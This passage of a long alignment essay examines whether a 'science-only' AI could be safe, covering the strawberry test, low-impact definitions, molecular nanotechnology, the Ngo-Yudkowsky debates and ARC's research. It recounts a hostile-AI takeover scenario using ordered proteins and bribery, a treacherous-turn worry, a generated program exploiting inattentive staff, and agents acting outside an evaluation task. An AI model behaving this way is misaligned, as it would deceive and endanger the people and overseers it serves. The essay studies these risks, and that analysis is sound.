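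He also describes a design that resembles a strict science-only AI. Its developers would somehow make it think only about structures smaller than 10 micrometres, or only about one particular five cubic feet of space. They would also keep its intelligence only slightly above human level and make it want to build the right machine. An AI that never thinks about its operators can't plan to deceive them, and one that never thinks about itself is less likely to resist shutdown. Bensinger has a hunch that being able to limit an AI's thinking this way would get humanity more than 80% of the way to safety, but he doesn't know how to do it. *Task-directed AGI*, an article in the online alignment reference Arbital, lists a similar open problem, which is to build an AI that never wants to know what is in your basement, whatever else it learns.

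### Objections to the test

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, doubts that the strawberry task is the easier one. She thinks an agent's preferences may have a fairly short mathematical definition, while the meaning of "undesirable side effects" depends on a long list of things people care about. On this view, an AI might learn what people want more easily than it could learn to avoid such side effects. Yudkowsky replies that no instrument can measure what people would want in situations far outside their experience, and that an AI could fool the people who rate its behaviour. Bensinger accepts that Kosoy could be right about the difficulty but thinks the larger task would take too long.

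Kosoy's objection matters a lot for a science-only AI. If "nothing else" means "nothing people would mind", the AI lacks the knowledge to follow that instruction, so people would have to specify physical limits instead.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, points out that an AI that cared about people might fail the test, because about 1.8 people die every second and it might refuse to stand idle while it could help them. An AI could therefore be aligned in the wider sense without passing. This is no objection to a science-only AI, which would have no reason to interrupt its work to rescue anyone. Turner also argues that training tends to produce lasting drives, so a system that had learned to want a strawberry would probably want another. This is a serious problem for a science-only AI that acts by itself, but less serious for one that produces a design and leaves people to grow the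 strawberry.

A pseudonymous commentator, faul_sname, objects that the capability may amount to solving a huge number of ordinary laboratory problems. Researchers could start with genetically identical strawberry ovules and learn to grow them into fruit without a plant, as others have partly done with tomatoes. They could simplify the genome, control growth with light and chemicals, and keep fixing problems until two fruits matched. faul_sname guesses that this would take a thousand people a hundred years. Another commentator replies that tiny differences would grow during development, so the process would need constant measurement and correction inside the fruit, and faul_sname largely agrees.

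This is encouraging for a science-only AI, because it suggests that the task needs many small discoveries rather than one incomprehensible leap. But progress would be slow, because a strawberry takes about five weeks to develop from a flower. A laboratory could run only about 100 rounds of full-length experiments in a decade, however fast the AI thought between them. It could run many experiments in each round, but it could not use a result before the fruit had grown.

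Other critics would prefer a more familiar task, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Bensinger thinks that is too easy, because a person could watch every step or even steer the robot. An AI that did something no person could follow would provide better evidence about alignment.

### Can physics define "nothing else"?

The AI can't leave every atom outside the strawberries alone, since it has to get the material from somewhere. Bensinger would let people fill a room or even a football stadium with supplies. He uses "nothing else" to mean that the AI doesn't steer the wider world.

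Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to define a general idea of low impact, so that even an AI with a dangerous goal would not change the world extensively. If a definition used only physics, a science-only AI could apply it without knowing what people value. Arbital's *Low impact* considers one way to do this. The AI compares the world after its plan with the world if it had done nothing, and pays a penalty for the difference:

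impact = expected distance between (outcome of the plan) and (outcome of doing nothing)

Suppose "distance" means how far each atom ends up from where it would otherwise have been, added up over all atoms. This definition fails because the penalty would hardly distinguish growing strawberries carefully from causing a catastrophe. The atmosphere contains about 10⁴⁴ molecules and its motion is chaotic, so even the warm air from a greenhouse would eventually change the world's weather, leaving a typical air molecule thousands of kilometres from where it would have been. The total impact of growing strawberries would then be over 10⁴⁷ kilometres. Flattening a city with a billion tonnes of buildings and scattering the rubble over ten kilometres would add less than a billionth to that.

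The AI could instead count only changes it can foresee. It can't predict next month's weather with or without the greenhouse, so its two forecasts are the same and it doesn't count changes in the weather, but it still counts the city's destruction. Arbital points out that this rule might allow the AI to release a poison as long as it couldn't predict who would be hurt. The AI might also cancel out its effects in terrible ways, such as curing cancer and then killing other people to keep the death rate at its previous level.

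A sealed room works better. Suppose the AI may use only the supplies inside, may release no more than 20 kilowatts of heat and no gas, and has 60 days. Afterwards, the operators burn everything except the strawberries. These limits are all physical, so the AI doesn't have to judge what people would mind. They also address one objection to Bensinger's design, that intense activity in a small space could release dangerous amounts of heat.

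However, the strawberries still leave the room. They only have to match at the level of cells, so the AI can choose many of their molecules. Someone comparing two 20-gram strawberries cell by cell could overlook an object the size of a bacterium, which weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If that object could copy itself once a day without running out of material, its descendants would weigh about 1,000 tonnes after 70 days. A limit on the total mass leaving the room would not prevent this.

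The operators could photograph the strawberries through a window and burn them too. The limits would then contain physical side effects, assuming the room did not leak. The photographs could still affect whoever looked at them, but an AI without models of humans would struggle to exploit that. Physical terms are therefore enough to define restraint for an experiment that stays in a room, but not for a useful product, because someone has to decide which of its effects on the outside world are welcome. Arbital gives the example of an AI that paints every car pink. One consequence of the finished job is that people will notice their cars are pink, which is fine. Another, if the paint consists of self-copying machines, is that the machines may go on spreading.

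A more modest arrangement is for the AI to list the physical effects of its plan in order of size and ask people about the large ones. This suits a science-only AI well, because it can work out the physics and leave the value judgments to people. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* adds that, when machines remain active, an order to stop must stop the machines the AI has already made as well as the AI itself.

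### Drexler's molecular factories

K. Eric Drexler, who much later produced designs for specialised AI, worked out the physics of molecular manufacturing in *Nanosystems* (1992). In the central process, mechanosynthesis, a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on the object under construction, so that a bond forms only there. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules drift through a liquid and react when they happen to meet in the right way.

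Heat makes everything vibrate, so the machine's arm has to be stiff enough to hit its target. The typical error in its position is

σ = √(kT / s)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *s* is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has a typical error of 0.02 nanometres. If possible bonding sites are a quarter of a nanometre apart, it will stray more than halfway to the next site about once in a billion attempts. At 2 newtons per metre, this happens about once in 170 attempts. Drexler therefore favoured diamond-like materials, which are much stiffer than proteins.

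Eric Drexler calculated that a factory weighing about a kilogram could make roughly a kilogram of products in an hour. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if each working tip placed a million atoms a second, the factory would need about 14 million billion tips. Molecular machines would have to build the factory's parts, since no other known method could produce so many.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought this was impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the atoms it had to control and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his machines didn't need a finger for every atom. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already bring molecules together in the right position without fingers.

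Drexler and Smalley continued their argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley asked whether Drexler's machines would use something like enzymes. If so, he said, they would need water and could not make many of the materials engineers want. Drexler answered that he meant a different kind of chemistry, with stiff machines working in a vacuum. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together is not enough to make them react as intended, because the surrounding atoms also affect the outcome.

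Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. In the same year, researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put another in its place, using only mechanical force. But Smalley reasonably demanded evidence that reactions could be controlled, and Drexler had calculations but no working example. Neither man showed whether a complete factory was possible.

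The US National Research Council reached a similar position in *A Matter of Size* (2006), its review of the government's nanotechnology programme. It accepted that researchers could do the theoretical calculations but said that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that real systems would achieve. It also found no way to tell which research path would work best and recommended funding experiments that could be connected to the theory.

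### What laboratories can build

A few specialised laboratories now place individual atoms routinely, though slowly. Zyvex Labs in Texas sells a machine that removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, drawing lines less than a nanometre wide. Silicon Quantum Computing in Sydney uses a similar technique to position phosphorus atoms, and in 2025 its researchers reported an 11-qubit quantum processor made this way. These machines mostly make patterns on flat surfaces. Even at one atom per second, a single tip would need about 1.6 billion years to assemble a millionth of a gram of carbon.

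DNA nanotechnology has the opposite strengths. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of Caltech introduced DNA origami, in which about 200 short strands fold a long one into a chosen shape. The strands assemble themselves, so a single test tube can produce billions of copies. Laboratories have since built boxes, arms and rotating motors. But DNA is soft, and the positions a designer can choose on Rothemund's structures are about 6 nanometres apart, more than 20 times the spacing in Drexler's calculation.

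Designed proteins are smaller and more precise, and can assemble themselves. David Baker's laboratory reported protein axles and rotors in 2022, though only random motion turned them. In 2025 it reported new enzymes that speed up a multistep reaction, but they were slower than the best natural ones.

A molecule that David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made in 2017 may be the nearest thing to a programmable assembler. Its arm moves a piece of material between two reaction sites, and chemists change the order of the steps to choose which of four products it makes. As of 2025, nobody had built a molecular machine that makes the parts for another one like it, or produced useful amounts of a diamond-like material by mechanosynthesis.

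### How much could a computer design?

Molecular engineering seems ideal for a science-only AI because the laws that govern atoms are well known, though applying them takes a lot of computation. Exact calculations are possible only for the smallest systems, so chemists choose between approximations. The figures below are typical, with errors in kilocalories per mole, a standard unit for the energy of a reaction.

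| Method | Usual size of system | Cost of doubling the number of atoms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled cluster | Tens of atoms | 128 times as much | About 1 |
| Density functional theory | Hundreds of atoms | 8 times as much | Often 2 to 5 for the energy needed to start a reaction |
| Machine-learned model | Thousands to millions of atoms | About twice as much | Close to the calculations it learned from, but unreliable for unfamiliar chemistry |
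| Classical molecular dynamics | Millions of atoms | About twice as much | Usually can't simulate bonds forming or breaking |

Small errors in calculated energies matter because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. Suppose a calculation shows that an unwanted reaction needs 8 kilocalories per mole more than the wanted one. At room temperature, the unwanted reaction should happen about once in 670,000 attempts. If the true difference is 4, it will happen about once in 820. A part that takes 10,000 steps to build would then contain about 12 defects, though the designer expected almost none.

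Simulation speed is another obstacle. Simulations of molecular motion usually advance by about two millionths of a billionth of a second per step. The specialised supercomputer Anton 3 can simulate about 100 microseconds a day for a million atoms. At that speed, simulating one second of a molecular machine's operation would take 27 years. Simulating a whole factory atom by atom is infeasible, so a designer has to simulate small parts and rely on simpler rules about how they fit together.

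AI is already reducing the computing time this work requires. In 2025 Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million calculations that took about six billion processor-hours. Models trained on it can give similar answers about 10,000 times faster. Their training data contains molecules and energies but no information about what people want. A science-only AI could improve such models and search far more designs than a human team could.

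In mechanosynthesis, calculation has already gone far ahead of experiment. In *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle described nine molecular tools for building diamond. They simulated 65 reaction sequences with 328 steps and checked 354 ways those steps could go wrong. The work took about 102,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $5,000 at five cents per processor-hour.

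Also in 2008, a British research council gave Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham about £1.7 million to test such ideas. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms with a microscope tip but did not publish a demonstration of the diamond-building sequences. One of the main difficulties was finding out which atoms were at the end of the tip, whereas in a simulation the designer chooses them. Researchers also need experiments to discover contamination, surface defects and wear, because a simulation includes only the problems someone has put in.

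### A short route through proteins?

Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could avoid most of this slow work. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he describes how a hostile AI might do it. The AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins assemble into a simple factory, which builds stronger machinery. That machinery eventually produces "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air.

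He argues that existing physics and biology show such machines are possible, and that the history of protein folding shows intelligence can achieve more than critics expect. People used to tell him that even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how proteins fold, but he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2. He also argues that a developer could never let an AI make a million failed attempts at nanotechnology, so the AI would need abilities that extend well beyond its training.

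AlphaFold helps his case less than he suggests. It learned from a large archive of known protein structures, and there is no comparable collection of working molecular factories. Predicting how a natural protein folds is also easier than designing dozens of new ones that work together.

Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, made a broader criticism in *Soft Machines* (2004). He argued that constant collisions with water molecules and strong attraction between surfaces make small versions of ordinary machinery poorly suited to the nanoscale. Living cells work because they exploit softness and random motion. Drexler's factories avoid water by operating in a vacuum, but Yudkowsky's route has to start with soft proteins in water and end with stiff diamond. This transition is the least developed part of his account. A 2007 roadmap that Drexler helped write proposed making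 the transition through a series of progressively stiffer materials, each with its own experiments.

The pseudonymous scientist titotal examined the diamond part of the story in *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (2023). He found that few people had worked on diamond mechanosynthesis, that experiments lagged far behind simulations, and that an AI would probably need to do long laboratory research. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a different criticism in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects weaker AI systems to transform research, or to become dangerous in more ordinary ways, before any system can overpower humanity with nanotechnology.

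The disagreement is largely about how often a new design works the first time. Suppose the first protein factory needs 30 new parts. About a fifth of RFdiffusion's designs attached to their targets, so assume each part has a 20% chance of working. The chance that all 30 work on the first attempt is then about 1 in 10²¹. At 99% per part, it would be 74%. But if the designer orders 20 versions of each part and tests all 600 separately, the chance of finding at least one working version of every part is about 71%, even at 20% per design.

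These figures assume that the parts fail independently and that good parts will work together, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Still, the comparison suggests that laboratory testing can make up for a lot of missing foresight. Yudkowsky's hostile AI has to hide its work and get nearly everything right at once. A science-only AI with honest operators could test each part openly, without bribing anyone, so it would have a better chance of developing molecular machines than the short route suggests, though it would probably need years of experiments.

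### Interpreting success and failure

A science-only AI that grew two strawberries with matching cells would prove it could do original biology at a very high level. If it did the work in a sealed room and then stopped, it would also show some restraint. But it might have stopped only because it knew of nothing outside the room. Such restraint is useful while the ignorance lasts, but developers could infer little from it about how the system would behave if it learned more. Failing to match the cells would be weak evidence against the approach, since plants grow slowly and most useful inventions don't need such exact copies. An attempt to take control of the room's power supply would be much stronger evidence, because it would mean that keeping out models of humans had not kept the system from seeking control.

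Success with nanotechnology would be stronger evidence of usefulness than success with the strawberry problem. A factory that could make stiff, atomically precise parts in quantity would be valuable for computing and medicine, and might make a pivotal act possible. But it would be much weaker evidence of restraint, because the operators would have asked for machines that act on the world. Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, which he doesn't recommend, is melting the specialised chips that run AI. Machines that could do that would have to operate among people and buildings, well outside a sealed room.

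Failure would be harder to interpret. The AI might have lacked ability, the experiments might have been too few, or diamond-building factories might be impractical no matter who designs them. Developers could separate these explanations by making the AI record a prediction before each experiment. If it gave each of 300 reaction steps a 99% chance of working, about three should fail. If 60 failed, its models of the chemistry would be wrong, and running the same models with more computing power would not help. If only three failed but the complete machine still didn't work, the developers would know to check how the parts fit together.

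## Can scientific ability at that level be had without general agency?

To run years of experiments on molecular machines, an AI would have to set itself intermediate goals, notice when a plan was failing and find another. An AI seeking power would need the same skills. If advanced science can't be done without general agency, the ability to pursue ends in the wider world, then keeping human models out of training gives only temporary protection, because the AI could learn about people later.

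Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in writing in September 2021, and Nate Soares moderated. Ngo thought an AI could be far better than people at science while being much less of an agent. Yudkowsky thought that level of scientific ability would probably come with general agency in any system developers were likely to build soon.

### A mathematician with no plans

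Ngo imagined training an AI to prove theorems, perhaps by having one program generate problems for another to solve. He expected that it could become far better than any human mathematician without acquiring goals about the real world. He took some encouragement from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but became incoherent when it ran for long.

Ngo also argued that evolution shaped human brains for surviving and competing with other people, and hardly at all for science. A machine trained directly on science should therefore reach Einstein's level in physics more easily than the same level at taking over the world. Human genes also pass on very little knowledge, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours brains that can learn almost anything. An AI, however, keeps what it learns in training. Yudkowsky accepted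 these differences but gave them less weight than Ngo did.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Developers might train it to refuse blue cars, but they couldn't expect it to be unable to drive them just because every car in training was red, since driving has nothing to do with paint. He thinks proving theorems, chipping stone tools and outwitting rivals have about as much in common as driving red cars and driving blue ones. In each case, the mind searches for a sequence of steps that leads to a wanted result. Mathematicians, for example, prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Evolution rewarded toolmaking and scheming, and humans with the same genes later built nuclear power plants.

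In another session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why one skill should apply so widely. Yudkowsky said that the brain is large but the pattern that makes its parts work together is simple, and simple patterns apply in many situations. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was trusting one big idea too much, as he had when he stressed self-improving AI and overlooked how far developers could get with more computing power. Yudkowsky admitted the oversight but said it concerned a different subject.

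*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* offers another explanation for the jump from chimpanzees to humans. Chimpanzees had almost no culture to build on, so evolution had little reason to select them for developing technology. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so they have no such jump ahead of them. This reply is weaker for a science-only AI, which could read textbooks but would miss most of that culture.

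Yudkowsky also warned that people who don't know what theorem proving requires will imagine it is more separate from other abilities than it is. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make people lump abilities together, and Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume anything able to see could also hear. The car comparison therefore shows what would follow if science and seizing power were as alike as driving cars of two different colours, but it doesn't establish that they are.

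### The theorem just out of reach

Yudkowsky conceded that an AI might prove a difficult conjecture without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He imagined aliens promising to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a claim about prime factors that most experts regarded as unproved. He thought developers might get the proof from a system that had memorised a huge number of fairly shallow patterns by playing against itself, with a separate program directing its efforts through a deep search. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out.

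He also conceded that an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if its general intelligence were that of a "village idiot". He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo wanted a system that understood mathematics, and perhaps other sciences, better than people do, so the concession covers only part of what Ngo hoped for.

Yudkowsky and Ngo identified three ways science demands more than proof: people have to be able to judge the answer, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to design experiments, which means planning actions for their effects. Yudkowsky considered analyzing data that others had already collected, such as the results from a particle collider, more dangerous than pure mathematics but less dangerous than active science. By that standard, searching a database for a solar-cell crystal is safer than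 growing matching strawberries, even though neither task involves understanding people.

### Could developers limit the planning?

Ngo suggested training an AI only on experiments that last hours or days. It might then lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because training hadn't rewarded a long memory. Yudkowsky pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, but the same increase would let an AI trained on three-day experiments plan for a month.

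Ngo also asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its effort on the scientific problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that even 1% would be lethal in a system that could design nanomachines. His worry is easier to understand at the scale of recent AI projects. If 10,000 agents each worked for 88 hours, roughly the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, 1% of their time would be 8,800 hours, or more than four years of full-time human work.

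Another possibility was an AI that only writes plans for imaginary situations and never acts. Yudkowsky thought it might be a little safer but only one line of code away from the dangerous version, since someone could describe the real world to it and carry out the plan it wrote. Soares explained in his notes on the debate that any plan that works despite obstacles has to include ways of getting back on course, whoever or whatever wrote it, and that people trying to stop the plan are one kind of obstacle.

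That argument is strongest for plans that have to succeed against human opposition. A plan for making a crystal has to correct for impurities and changes in temperature, but it doesn't need a response to a hostile government. A science-only AI could be very good at handling setbacks in a laboratory and have no methods for dealing with people. Yudkowsky would answer that the underlying skill is the same and the AI lacks only the knowledge. If so, the restriction would work only until the AI acquired that knowledge.

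### What would change their minds?

Both men named things that would surprise them.

| Observation | Who would have to reconsider | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models can't learn to reason until they have trained as agents in complex environments | Ngo | Early models learned some reasoning from text alone, but the strongest models also train by trial and error, often as agents |
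| Problems that looked like searches for high-scoring plans turn out to be something else | Yudkowsky | No clear case, although AlphaFold 2 solved protein folding with less general intelligence than he could have predicted |
| Designing a molecular factory takes no kind of thinking that protein folding doesn't | Yudkowsky | Nobody has designed a working factory |

Yudkowsky said that one of the more plausible "miracles" that could save humanity was an AI that designed nanotechnology using shallow patterns and never learned enough to notice people. He didn't expect this to happen.

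In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for a test on which they would make opposite predictions. Ngo argued that weak and brilliant human thinkers have much the same kind of brain, so it would be odd if the limits of narrow AI fell exactly between them. If a narrow system could do better research than a weak thinker, it should soon rival a brilliant one. Yudkowsky suspected that the limits fell below even the weak thinker. They considered testing whether an AI could do well on economics quizzes or write papers that passed peer review. Yudkowsky thought an AI could do both by rearranging what other people had written, so he wanted to see ideas that nobody had published.

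New theorems with machine-checked proofs avoid that problem, because neither reviewers' taste nor clever paraphrase can make a false proof pass. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was certainly new, but it came from a general model working with a mathematician, not from the shallow prover in Yudkowsky's concession. Ngo could point out that AI reached this level in mathematics without trying to take over the world, while Yudkowsky could note that the systems that did it can also write software, run for days and discuss politics. The result shows that machines can prove theorems that had defeated everyone, but not that they can do so without general abilities.

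### Learning about people later

Rohin Shah of DeepMind thinks the safety of a science-only AI depends on how capable it is. In February 2021 he discussed the design with Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, who favoured more work on it, while Shah preferred methods that use human feedback. Both were concerned about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it can get away with acting against people. To succeed, the AI has to predict what people will notice and how they will respond. Shah therefore mostly accepted that a science-only AI would be safer than the alternatives if it was only somewhat more intelligent than humans.

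He was "way more scared" of a science-only AI far beyond that level. If it had goals, it would probably want more resources. That would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people, and it could learn about them very quickly. An AI trained on human feedback would know about people too, but its developers could at least hope they had taught it to help people, whereas a science-only AI would have had no such training.

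AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself, shows how quickly an AI can learn a new subject. In 2017 it started with only the rules of chess and overtook the leading chess program after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Learning about people would be harder, because an AI can't practise on them millions of times in private and would need data about them instead. Developers could withhold that data for a while, but they would gradually reveal something about themselves through their questions and corrections.

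Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the design forever. He saw it as a way to postpone the problem, and Shah did not object to postponing it. Garrabrant was unsure which parts of agency any powerful thinker must develop. A system might, for example, learn to direct its own effort without representing itself as an agent. If even hard mathematics requires thinking about agents, he said, many plans are doomed. An audience member added that an AI with a general understanding of agents might attack its operators without knowing that they were human.

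Shah's argument implies that developers should stop well short of the most capable AI they could build. That is awkward for supporters of the design, because the most valuable tasks, such as inventing molecular factories, may need a more capable AI than he considers relatively safe.

### Models that build other models

The AI might also get around the restriction without ever thinking about people, by creating the less restricted models that Hubinger warns about.

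Suppose a chemical company asks a science-only AI to reduce waste at a factory. The AI writes a small program that adjusts the valves and learns from the results. After a few months, the program has detected that the night shift ignores certain alarms, and it starts making risky adjustments at night. The program now has a crude model of human behavior, but an inspector would find nothing wrong with the AI that wrote it, which was limited to chemistry and statistics.

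Hubinger notes that, whatever method is used to control a model's internal goals, its guarantees are hard to extend to further models that the first one finds. He calls the problem particularly pernicious for science-only AI, because the safety of the design depends heavily on what the model doesn't consider. Machine learning is a technical subject, and an AI that is good at engineering will often find that the best solution is a program that learns. Developers could forbid such programs but would lose many useful products. They could instead inspect each new program as carefully as the original AI and control the data it receives, which would be practical for a few programs but not for thousands.

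This problem exists regardless of who is right about red and blue cars. Even if advanced chemistry involves no general agency, an AI chemist that can write learning programs can produce a system more general than itself.

### Does training in mathematics carry over?

If Yudkowsky is right about shared patterns, training a model on mathematics should improve it at other things. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They examined more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning and found that most that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at general tasks, while copies rewarded for correct answers improved in other subjects as well.

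The training may have drawn out abilities that the model already had from earlier training on a vast amount of human writing. The result may therefore support Yudkowsky less than it first seems to, even though a science-only AI would probably also learn from rewards for correct answers. Two other studies support the idea that such training draws out existing abilities. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of task. Mathematics, programming and science, which are common in the text that models are first trained on, improved easily with training in other subjects. Logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables mostly needed training of their own.

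In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained one mathematical language model with random rewards, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by about 29. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from something the model could already do. Random rewards didn't reliably help other families of models.

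The same difficulty affects evidence about behaviour. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that general agents given a technical evaluation task had acted outside it. Those agents had already learned about computers, tests and the people who set tests. Their behaviour is a good reason to worry about general agents, but weak evidence about a system that has never had that knowledge.

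A fairer test starts with an untrained network. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Michael Hu and colleagues trained small language models first on artificial strings of symbols, such as nested brackets, and then on ordinary language. A model with a billion parameters predicted text as accurately as one trained only on ordinary language, with a third less training. Practice with formal patterns gave it a head start on human language, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the model still needed roughly a billion tokens of training, so withholding human text would have kept it ignorant. A much larger model with years of scientific training might need far less.

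### Provers outside their field

The narrowest provers show almost no sign of general ability. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind program for school-level competition geometry, has a language model trained only on about 100 million computer-generated examples. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) reports that it solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems, close to the average gold medallist. But its formal language had no way to state problems about geometric inequalities. AlphaProof covers much more mathematics, but at the 2024 Olympiad it failed on both problems in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement. It can't act outside Lean unless someone connects it to another program.

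Superhuman skill can also rest on shallow patterns. A strong amateur Go player learned the trick that had beaten KataGo and won 14 of 15 games against a similar program. He slowly surrounded a group of stones in a way that almost any human player would have noticed. This is close to the test that Yudkowsky and Ngo had agreed would reveal shallow learning, which was to see whether a system fails on an example slightly outside its training.

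These systems support Ngo's claim that ability in a technical field can advance far without general agency. They also support Yudkowsky's view that such ability may not be deep enough for the hardest science. Researchers have to cope with situations nobody has seen before, and a system that fails on unusual Go positions would probably fail on unusual experiments too. AlphaProof reduces this weakness by practicing on related problems, but this requires it to keep learning during use, and a science-only AI that did the same might start to learn about people.

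Restricted training is therefore most likely to prevent general agency in theorem proving and in the analysis of fixed data, where short tasks and automatic checks leave little need for long plans. It is much less likely to do so in laboratory research that runs for months. Developers could find out more by training a large model from scratch on science alone, then measuring how much data it needs to learn to predict human choices. If it needed nearly as much as an untrained model, Ngo's position would look much stronger. If a few hundred examples were enough, keeping human models out of its training would have achieved very little.

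## Which parts of alignment research could such a system do?

Hubinger thinks it could do none. He considers STEM AI the only one of his eleven proposals with this limitation, because its safety guarantees depend on the system not thinking about people in any way, including how to align AIs with them.

In his 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky called alignment research a more dangerous job for a powerful AI than engineering nanosystems, which he already regarded as lethally dangerous. He said that solving alignment seems to require writing AI code and modelling human psychology in tremendous detail, and that a powerful mind working on such subjects can easily find harmful strategies. He expected 98% of the first workable solution to consist of keeping the AI away from subjects it doesn't need. A science-only AI would avoid the psychology but could still write AI code, so his objection would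 still partly apply.

Ngo was more hopeful. He thought there was probably a wide range of intelligence between human level and the level at which an AI would decide to take over, and that AIs in that range could help solve the alignment problem. He also distinguished solving intellectual problems from achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever its developers call the task.

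General models now help with alignment research, as Ngo expected, though they are much weaker than the systems Yudkowsky feared. Whether a restricted AI could help depends on the task, because only some alignment research refers to people.

### The mathematics of learning

Learning theory studies how well a program's results on examples predict its results on new ones. Suppose training selects one model from |H| possible models, and that model gets all *n* of its training examples right. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is then no more than

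(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, ln |H| is about 780 billion, so guaranteeing an error rate below 1% would take about 78 trillion examples. Real networks often do well with far fewer, and nobody fully understands why. A science-only AI could work on this question without any knowledge of people. But the guarantee covers only examples of the same kind as those in training, and alignment researchers worry most about models that behave well in training and differently afterwards.

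The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to predict such changes from the numbers inside a model. Running the model on examples isn't enough, because a deceptive model might pass every test its developers think of.

A researcher at ARC illustrates the approach with prime factors. Suppose someone scores each number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and wants the average score. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen numbers score +1, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. A "mechanistic" estimator starts from a reason to expect the +1s and −1s to balance, and uses each result as information about that number alone, not about the numbers left unchecked. Its estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002, which is much nearer the truth.

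*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to simple neural networks with random weights, estimating each network's average output over random inputs. The method describes the spread of values in one layer by its mean, its correlations and its departures from a bell curve, then calculates the same description for the next layer. For a network with *n* units per layer and a small enough target error ε, its computing time grows as n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes beat sampling by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rare outputs, which matters because a catastrophic action might also be rare.

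Improving estimates for random networks is ideal work for a science-only AI, but these networks haven't learned anything. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC to improve the estimates, says the methods break down as networks get deeper and calls the problem for trained networks "remarkably hard".

ARC's full plan is to watch a model as it trains, use the structure that emerges to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train it until the estimate is acceptably low. Two parts of this plan involve people. The estimate needs a realistic range of inputs, and how often users ask for homework help or relationship advice can't be calculated from first principles. Someone also has to define good behaviour, which the ARC researcher considers the most neglected part of the agenda. A science-only AI could avoid the second problem for some technical catastrophes, such as a model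 copying itself to an outside computer, but not for a model that slowly misleads its users.

Even the mathematical part may fail. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He thinks everything a network does very likely has a good explanation, but he sees less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also argues that an explanation of why a model performs well could leave out its scheming, because the scheming contributes nothing to its performance.

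### Proofs about networks and designs

A compact proof guarantees something about a network without checking every possible input. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Their main networks picked the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Testing all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs showed an accuracy of about 99.9%. The researchers used their understanding of how the network found the largest number to write a much shorter proof, which guaranteed an accuracy of at least about 95%. Still shorter proofs guaranteed less. The main obstacle was that each step of an explanation leaves small errors, which add up.

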